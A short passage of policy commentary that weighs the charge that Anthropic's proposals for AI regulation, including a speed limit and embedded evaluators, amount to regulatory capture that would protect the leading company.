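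Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation. The accusation deserves an answer because Anthropic is among the leaders, can easily afford auditors, and would benefit if a limit on the pace of progress preserved the current ranking.

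The charge fits the fourth and fifth principles much better than the third. A speed limit could protect the leading company from its rivals, but embedded evaluators threaten the leader most because it has the most valuable secrets to lose. Anthropic would also have to keep accepting scrutiny after it became inconvenient. The risk of capture would rise if Anthropic helped choose its own evaluators or write the standards they apply. Its June proposal to have someone else assign evaluators would reduce that risk, while the Accord that Sacks praised leaves both tasks to the companies.
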